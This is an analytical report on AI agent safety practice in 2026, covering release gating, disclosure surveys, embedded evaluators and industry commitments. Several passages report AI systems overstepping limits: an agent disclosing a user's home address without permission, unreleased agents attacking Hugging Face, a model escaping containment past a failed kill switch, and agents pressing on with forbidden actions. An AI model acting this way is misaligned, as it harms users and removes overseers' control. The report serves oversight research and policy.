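None of the 16,600 attack emails caused harm, which is a good result but less conclusive than it looks. As in the Trajectory Labs test, the attempts are not independent, so a cautious reader would count only the 100 runs, and the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3% per run. Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its rules on when dots must ask for confirmation. OpenAI launched while still working on known vulnerabilities, reasoning that attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

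The results for consecutive tasks matter more for an agent that runs continuously. In these tests, the limits on what the dot could do often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to infer them. Doubling the number of intervening tasks roughly doubled the share of runs with a violation. None of the violations was severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into another. But the longest test had only twelve tasks, which a dot managing someone's inbox could exceed in a morning, and two data points are too few to show whether the rate keeps rising.

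In about one run in six, the model kept trying to take an action after a warning had forbidden it. When Auto-review had refused a command, the model did not complete the forbidden action in any run. The tests differ in other ways, but their results are consistent with the evidence from permissions and prompts that a limit works better when something other than the agent enforces it.

TechSpot reports that Muse, without permission, gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited the stranger over. The user could not take the address back. A separate check should catch this kind of harm.

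### Exposure that begins before release

OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had not installed anything. A rule requiring guardrails by launch day would not have helped, because the harm came before any launch.

OpenAI's rules already went further than that, but they still required safeguards too late. They required safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical level. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, was not involved in the incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face therefore fell under the weaker rule, which requires sufficient safeguards before a model is released to the public. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all training and testing with tools of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it is Critical.

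Companies can apply the same orders of release internally, with employees and test systems in place of customers. OpenAI now blocks internal use of new Astra models until they pass alignment tests, then restricts their use for a period before most staff can use them as coding agents. This is a gated release followed by a limited preview, weeks or months before any customer is involved. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with sandboxes at the research stage.

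A company can find it harder to get safeguards right for internal research than for a public launch. Nobody announces when researchers first connect a model to a tool, and this may happen hundreds of times. Outsiders also can't check the guardrails and may not hear about failures. Jackson writes that OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data and that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. By the end of September, TechSpot had also reported that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. If that was a new escape, the August controls had not blocked every way out.

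Safeguards therefore have to be ready before an agent could affect anyone outside the company. For the AI travel agent, that would mean before the first test on a live airline website, even if customers don't have it yet. Until then, engineers can test it on a copy of the site on a closed network, where a mistake can't cancel a real flight.

### What holding back costs

The most obvious loss from delaying a launch is the use people would have made of the model, and the size of that loss depends on what they can use in the meantime. In the earlier example of a million users, each week of guarded use was worth $1.5 million. If an existing model provides 90% of that value, postponing its successor costs about $150,000 a week. OpenAI's customers were in this position after the halt, since they still had GPT-6 Astra. People had less to fall back on when Mythos Preview was held back, and those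 who lost most were probably defenders who could have used it to find flaws in their own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits on Astra will also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI expects its checks to interrupt ordinary tasks too, including long ones unrelated to security. Early access for defenders reduces this disruption, but small organisations with few security staff are unlikely to be among the first to get it.

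Holding back a launch can also help a company's rivals. In the week that OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google also updated their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constellation Research thought OpenAI had already fallen behind its rivals' pace. After the September halt, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's caution protects those who switch only if Anthropic's model is safer than the one OpenAI withheld. It may well be, since OpenAI withheld its model for specific faults, but nobody has published a comparison.

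None of these delays was long enough to be ruinous. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical, and OpenAI still launched dots and a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after the halt. The delays are evidence that a leading company can wait a few weeks without ruinous harm, but they are weak evidence of whether it would wait six months or whether a company in fifth place would wait at all.

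A developer that holds a model back from customers can still let its own staff use it. OpenAI credits its internal use of Astra with shaping the guardrails it later gave customers.

A company could go further and keep its strongest models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers and from agents that overstep in customers' accounts, but it would not protect another company in Hugging Face's position. It would also give the developer a growing research advantage and give outsiders fewer chances to find flaws like those the UK institute found in Astra.

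An internal model needs fewer guardrails against malicious users, because a company can choose its staff, but it needs at least as much containment as a public one. It may run with refusals switched off, close to the company's own code and other models' files. A developer that relaxes the sandbox because a model is unreleased moves the risk from its customers to itself and to anyone its network can reach.

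## Surveys of what developers disclose and which promises they keep

The delays of 2026 show how two leading companies behave. Researchers have also compared many other companies or products by asking the same questions about each. Nearly all of these surveys rely on what companies publish, so they are better evidence of openness than of safety.

### Thirty agents

The most detailed survey of agents is the AI Agent Index, which university researchers maintain. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The second edition describes agents as of 31 December 2025, and no later one seems to have appeared.

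*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the index, covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, make changes outside the chat window, handle general tasks, and have either a large audience or a prominent developer. Thirteen automate business processes, twelve are chat products with tools (including Claude Code), and five operate a browser or a whole device.

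The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety, using public documents, websites and demos. A second person checked every entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour.

| What the developer had published by the end of 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
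| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |

The four agents with their own evaluations were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers relied on tests of the underlying model. Such tests can show whether a model refuses to write malware, but not whether an agent built on it will cancel the wrong flight, because that also depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The count depends on the definition, since a case study in the same paper lists a dedicated safety report only for ChatGPT agent and the Google product.

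Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. Business agents had the most gaps, partly because their developers often leave safety to the customer. For seven of the thirteen business agents, developers offered guardrails that customers could set up but described no sandbox. If a customer never sets up the guardrails, the result is closer to releasing features before guardrails than to releasing them together.

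Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and substantive replies covered just four agents. The empty fields are therefore slightly stronger evidence than a failed web search would be, though a company may ignore such a request for many reasons.

The AI Agent Index can't show whether agents are becoming safer. Its *Further Details* explains that only nine fields carried over unchanged from the first edition. The second edition also left out internal products and limited pre-releases, so a developer still holding an agent back or testing it with a few volunteers would not appear.

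### Promises to the White House

Other surveys start from what companies promised. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their AI models, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models internally and with outside experts, protecting the models from theft, and rewarding people who report flaws.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the question described. Two of the researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

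The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published tests covering every type of risk named in the first commitment.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's guardrails. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the individual scores, since eleven companies got zero and none got full marks, so the average can't be above 21%. Some companies may not have disclosed their defences because describing them would help thieves.

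That excuse is less convincing for the next-weakest commitment, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This commitment is especially relevant to companies that plan to repair guardrails after launch, since outsiders found many of the flaws in Comet, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Much of that score doesn't reflect actual labelling, because half of the companies made no models that generate images or audio and got most of the points automatically.

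Even a deserved point doesn't prove that the promise changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed.

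Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 MIT Technology Review article whose reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six answered, and their answers showed more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding people who report flaws. This broadly agrees with the scores.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of practices, including how they test models, treat whistleblowers and plan for extreme risks. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June and graded the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

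| Company | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its views affect the scoring. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that call and still build excellent sandboxes. The panel also includes the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. None of this makes the evidence wrong, but the separate grades are more useful than the overall one to a reader who cares only about agent guardrails.

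The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to answer. Answering also helps a company's score, because it is one of the indicators and gives the reviewers more to credit.

Reviewers found almost no company whose safety tests had received a truly independent review, so most developers that make a release depend on safety tests still judge the results themselves. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Hugging Face incident later showed why that period matters. OpenAI drew criticism for its answer, but no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

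The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding.

### What published documents miss

All three surveys can miss guardrails that a company has but never describes, as their authors admit. The Future of Life Institute writes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful.

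Staufer and colleagues found no third-party testing of Perplexity's Comet. Trail of Bits had audited it before launch, but its account of the audit came out only in 2026, after the index had closed. The index entry therefore described the public record correctly but gave the wrong impression of what Perplexity had done.

A disclosed safeguard can still be ineffective. Claude Code had a perfect disclosure record in the index, but its well-documented approval prompts stopped few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's later study.

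Suppose 20 of 30 agents have a guardrail that works, and 12 of their developers describe it. Another four developers describe one that fails. A survey that counts these descriptions finds 16 guardrails. If six of the developers who hadn't described their working guardrails do so the next year, the total rises to 22, although no user is any safer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that disclosure scores can swing widely. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades model developers on disclosure, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. It seems unlikely that the companies' practices improved and then worsened that quickly.

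Published documents are still useful, because a customer can't rely on a guardrail that nobody has described, and a company that publishes a false claim takes a legal and commercial risk. But someone has to test a guardrail to find out whether it works, and only an insider can find out how a company uses its own models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

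Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then, staff may have used it for months, and the testers can't see whether the company's monitors cover all of that use.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company's first team of evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, naming four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

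| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A few models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected safety tests |
| What the company can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
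| Further limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe Apollo's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about unreleased models, which no outsider can test. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks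 a lot like contract work.

An early result shows both the value and the limits of this access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they still have to take on trust.

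METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic wrote that the true figure was plausibly above two. Neither statement is false, but a survey of published documents would have included only the more confident one.

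Critics think the arrangements are too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that evaluators learn from employees what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

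Gyges objects even to the Anthropic arrangement, because METR has social ties to AI companies' staff, too few people, and only powers that Anthropic can withdraw. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This removes one of the incentives that made Anderson distrust evaluators hired by vendors. But the company still chooses the evaluator and, unlike a bank dealing with its supervisor, can refuse to let it return.

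### The missing dates

None of these surveys records whether guardrails arrived with a feature or later. Staufer and colleagues noted when each agent was released but described its guardrails as they stood at the end of 2025. If an agent launched in early 2024 and got a sandbox 18 months later, its entry would look the same as if it had launched with the sandbox. The embedded evaluators are unlikely to provide this information soon, since OpenAI's first assessments concern training and internal use, not product launches.

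A survey of timing would need at least three dates for each guardrail: when the feature reached all users, when the guardrail first existed, and when it was on by default. Public records already provide some of these dates for products covered in earlier sections.

| Product | Open to everyone | Guardrail | On by default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | First version | Virtual machine | First version | None |
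| Comet | October 2025 | Approval for logins and purchases | November 2025 | About a month |
| Claude Code | May 2025 | Classifier (auto mode) | September 2026, on every plan | About 16 months |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Sandbox | Still off in August 2026 | At least 9 months |

The gaps can't be used to rank the products, because the guardrails differ and Claude Code had approval prompts all along. Four well-known products are also weak evidence about the field as a whole. A proper survey would include limited previews, cancelled launches and the obscure agents that case reports miss. It would also need test results for each guardrail, the number of users during each gap and a count of the harm they suffered, which companies rarely publish.

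A study comparing incident rates would also have to be much larger than the AI Agent Index. Suppose 40% of agents released before their guardrails have a serious incident within a year, compared with 20% of those released with them. Researchers would need about 80 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 30 agents split evenly between the groups, the chance would be about one in four.

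The dates would be fairly easy to collect. Release notes often include them, and researchers could install old versions of agents that run on users' machines to check which settings were on. For agents that run on a company's servers, they would have to rely on old documentation. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page that the index links to, so a future edition could at least show which of the 30 agents' documented guardrails have changed since 2025.

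## How developers' commitments become norms, standards and laws

One company's promise protects only the people its own systems can affect. Everyone else benefits only if other developers adopt the same practice, which can become a norm as it spreads. A norm is a practice that developers follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches. Running agents in a sandbox would be a shared habit if every company did it simply because sandboxes were cheap, but it would be a norm if a company that launched an agent without one had to explain itself to customers, staff and the press.

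Norms are fragile because a developer's incentive to follow them depends on whether its rivals do. Suppose waiting eight weeks for a guardrail costs a developer $4 million in sales if its rivals also wait, and $10 million if they launch immediately. Breaking the norm costs it $6 million through bad press and lost customers and recruits. The developer does better by waiting while its rivals wait, but by launching once they launch, even if breaking the norm still costs $6 million. Either situation can last, and one or two large companies may be able to shift the industry from one to the other. The main advantage of a law is that a $12 million fine, for example, would make waiting cheaper whatever rivals did.

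### Four routes from a promise to common practice

| Route | How the practice spreads | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Rivals copy it because it works or attracts staff | Unusual details in common, a short delay, public credit to the first company |
| Customers' demands | Buyers refuse products without it | Contract terms, purchasing checklists, lost sales |
| Shared technical standards | Developers build to one specification | Version histories, test results, code that follows the specification |
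| Law | A government requires it | Changes around the legal deadline, including at companies that had resisted |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how companies come to imitate a competitor's responsible practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has seen something similar with customers and the media.

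This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose between the leading companies. But the rivals' own records would be better evidence than Anthropic's impression of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front of the field to influence others, which also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI.

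### The scaling policies

The best-documented case of a practice spreading concerns models, not agent features. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections against theft and misuse. The policy gated development as well as release, because Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the protections the company had ready.

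OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from Low to Critical in four areas of risk. In a statement the following May, OpenAI (2024) promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" until safeguards brought the score back down. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, which used "critical capability levels" instead of safety levels.

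Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if their safeguards couldn't keep its risks below that level. In under a year, one company's policy had become a promise by most of the leading developers, including some in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

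The policies had some effect on releases. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model needed the third level of protection, so it applied that level at launch. A company without such a policy might have waited for proof of danger before adding those protections.

### Influence or shared pressure?

The three frameworks are similar enough to suggest influence among them. Each names dangerous abilities in advance, tests for them and links them to safeguards. If the companies had only felt a need to look careful, they could have published a list of principles, as many had done before 2023.

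But the companies also shared an adviser and a deadline. METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked on the idea of scaling policies and promoted it to the whole field. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. In late October, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was preparing one. That gave OpenAI little time to build a policy by copying Anthropic's, though enough to borrow the outline.

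The timing of later frameworks also fits the pressure explanation. Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit. The signatories had agreed to publish theirs before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published within days of that summit. By METR's count, 12 companies had a published framework in 2025. If the companies had only been imitating each other, their publication dates would probably have been more spread out.

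OpenAI described the Seoul commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken", including its framework. OpenAI was therefore already following the practice, while a company like Amazon probably adopted it because of the commitments. Most likely, Anthropic and METR developed the form these frameworks took, and governments set the deadlines. If so, a developer that wants rivals to copy its agent guardrails needs both a good example and someone to ask those rivals for their own guardrails by a certain date.

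### Exceptions for rivals

The companies soon wrote exceptions into these promises, and the exceptions spread too.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards aren't ready (2023) | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a danger threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: drops the promise to pause on its own |
| Google DeepMind | Plan safeguards when a model nears a critical level (2024) | February 2025: adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
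| OpenAI | No release above "Medium" after safeguards (2023) | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's.

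A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has already done so is easier to defend for models that help people build weapons than for agents. Once a rival has released such a model, a second company may add little danger by releasing its own, and would mainly lose customers by withholding it. But a careless agent can leak its users' bank statements, and a second company's careless agent would add to that harm by leaking the statements of different people, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to release one.

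The condition that a company stay more protective than its rival can also allow a large drop in protection. If a rival blocks 60% of attacks, a company that used to block 95% could go down to 65% and still meet the condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized OpenAI because its 2025 revision also stopped requiring safety tests of some fine-tuned models (versions with additional training), and because the company left this out of its list of changes.

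The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest measures into the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. It would delay development only if it both considered itself the leader in AI development and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

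Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried in the same article that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Keeping a promise to pause alone is expensive and gives rivals a chance to get ahead, as in the example with the $10 million loss. But a fixed limit lets outsiders tell when a company has broken it, and a norm can't last without that. A new report every few months gives more information than the old promise did, but readers have to decide for themselves whether it describes a failure.

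### The announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic partly paused on its own nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Constantin (2026) reports three measures in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
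- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, improve. Some launches slipped as a result.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its capabilities teams. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

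Of the three, the pause on general release bears most directly on whether guardrails should ship with launches. It is a gated release for a whole class of models. But unless Anthropic names a threshold for its classifiers, outsiders can't check when the pause should end. Its conditions for Claude Mythos Preview had the same problem.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and is continuing its research in the meantime.

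The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but not much longer, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

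The forecast's figures are good evidence that the delay does little to slow AI down. They don't measure what Anthropic does with the time, so they are no evidence about whether the delay makes the next model safer. Six weeks of extra work on security could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

Critics who want a real slowdown were unimpressed by the 14-day offer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the offer, he changed the 50 to 85. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was really a pause, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training. Another replied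 that faking a pause would be a serious risk for the company because an employee could expose it. The METR staff inside Anthropic may also be able to check whether the pause is real.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that markets always punish a delay for safety.

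### How rivals responded

The clearest case in 2026 of one developer copying another's commitment began in September, when Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic and asked the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the next day Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

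Altman publicly credited Anthropic, which is the kind of evidence of influence that was missing for the scaling policies. But he added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the company had paused some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he says that the shift towards safety has a cost but is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. With that motive, OpenAI might have invited evaluators even without Anthropic's example. It made the same promise, but the terms it announced two months later were narrower than Anthropic's in several respects.

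No other developer was as quick to match the measures Anthropic announced in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These proposals are for all developers, and Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models the day before Anthropic's announcement, according to Constantin.

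In July 2026, 1,386 staff at these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expected OpenAI to find it difficult to get every leading developer to agree.

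Competition law is another obstacle, because a court may treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel. Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks. Constantin points out that the European Union can't easily do the same, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only comparable guidance on agreements about standards covers sustainability. A technical standard that leaves each company free to choose its launch date would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement on the dates.

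### Promises about models and promises about features

Nearly all the commitments so far concern whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, escape control or speed up AI research. They rarely cover what happens when a developer gives an existing model a new tool. Anthropic could keep every promise it made on 30 November and still let its browser extension pay bills next week, because the extension can run on a model that is already public.

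The distinction between models and agents is sometimes blurred. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model acted without permission, which is dangerous mainly when a model has tools. But a rule about models can't settle whether an agent needs a spending cap, because that depends on whether the agent can spend money.

The largest joint plan of autumn 2026 follows the same pattern. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

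1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the first three layers.

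The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

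If those meetings produce rules for agents, the accord could become more useful to ordinary users. For now, it applies to them only indirectly. OpenAI launched its dots on the day the accord was signed, and none of the four layers specifies whether purchases need approval from the first day. Perplexity and the OpenClaw Foundation, whose products had some of the widest gaps between features and guardrails, didn't sign.

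Two other plans came out in the same month. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) describes OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, which include containment, monitoring, the ability to undo changes, and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine, before a project starts, how it could fail. The guidelines apply to training, well before a feature reaches users.

OpenShell, part of NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, is free software that runs outside the model and limits what an agent can do. Another part, Sentry, runs on a separate NVIDIA chip and watches the agent. NVIDIA says Sentry stops the agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. A small developer could have OpenShell ready on launch day without building its own sandbox, which weakens the excuse that guardrails take too long. But Gibson writes that organisations can pick the parts they want, so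 the platform doesn't require anyone to switch guardrails on before launch. NVIDIA also sells the chips the platform works best on.

None of these joint plans expressly ties a new agent feature to a guardrail at launch. The nearest examples are promises about single products. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would open its browser extension to more people as the guardrails improved, and it strengthened them before the wider release. For a norm to form, several developers would have to make the same promise in a form outsiders can check, such as "no agent of ours will make payments until a spending limit is on by default".

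### Agent security standards

Standards bodies have begun to describe what those guardrails should be. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of the ten most serious risks for agentic applications, including hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges and poisoned memory. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more independence than its task requires. The travel agent, for instance, shouldn't be able to cancel bookings on its own if the user only asks it to make them.

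In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. Its work includes how an agent proves its identity and how a company limits what the agent may access. Guidance from both NIST and OWASP is voluntary.

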